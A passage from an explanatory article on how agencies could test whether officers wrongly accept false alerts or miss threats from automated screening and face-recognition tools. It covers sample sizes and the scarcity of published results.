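| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

Wrong alerts and missed threats need separate tests, because officers who reject 60 wrong alerts may still miss threats that the system fails to flag. The tests also need to cover many officers. If three people judge all 60 cases, the result mainly reflects how those three work, and the tests could miss a colleague who never looks at the image.

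To find out whether alerts change what officers do, an agency has to compare two groups, and the number of cases depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If wrong alerts raise needless stops from 25% to 50%, as in the invented results above, about 55 wrong alerts per group are enough, but the example had only 20. If the increase is from 10% to 15%, each group needs more than 680. A large agency could collect that many in a few months of routine testing, but a small police force probably could not, and might have to pool its results with others that use the same software.

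### Who publishes results

No airport, customs, border or police agency appears to publish tests that include both wrong alerts and unflagged threats. The figures that become public usually measure something else. In 2015, ABC News reported leaked results from American airports, where undercover investigators had got prohibited items past the checkpoint in 67 of 70 attempts. That result covers the whole checkpoint and does not separate the times the equipment raised no alarm from the times an officer dismissed one.

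In 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory published tests of face-recognition software that the police use. The tests measured the software's errors, not how well officers judge its alerts.

Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center, a public crime laboratory in Texas, has slipped mock cases, including fingerprint cases, into its examiners' normal work, and it has published results. The examiners know that the programme exists but are not supposed to recognise the test cases.

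Airports have a reason for secrecy, since a table of missed items would help smugglers. That reason is much weaker for wrong alerts. A police force could publish how many wrong face matches it gave its officers, how many they accepted and the upper limit on the acceptance rate that these figures imply, without helping anyone avoid detection. A passenger-data unit could publish the same figures for alerts about people who share a name with somebody on a watchlist.
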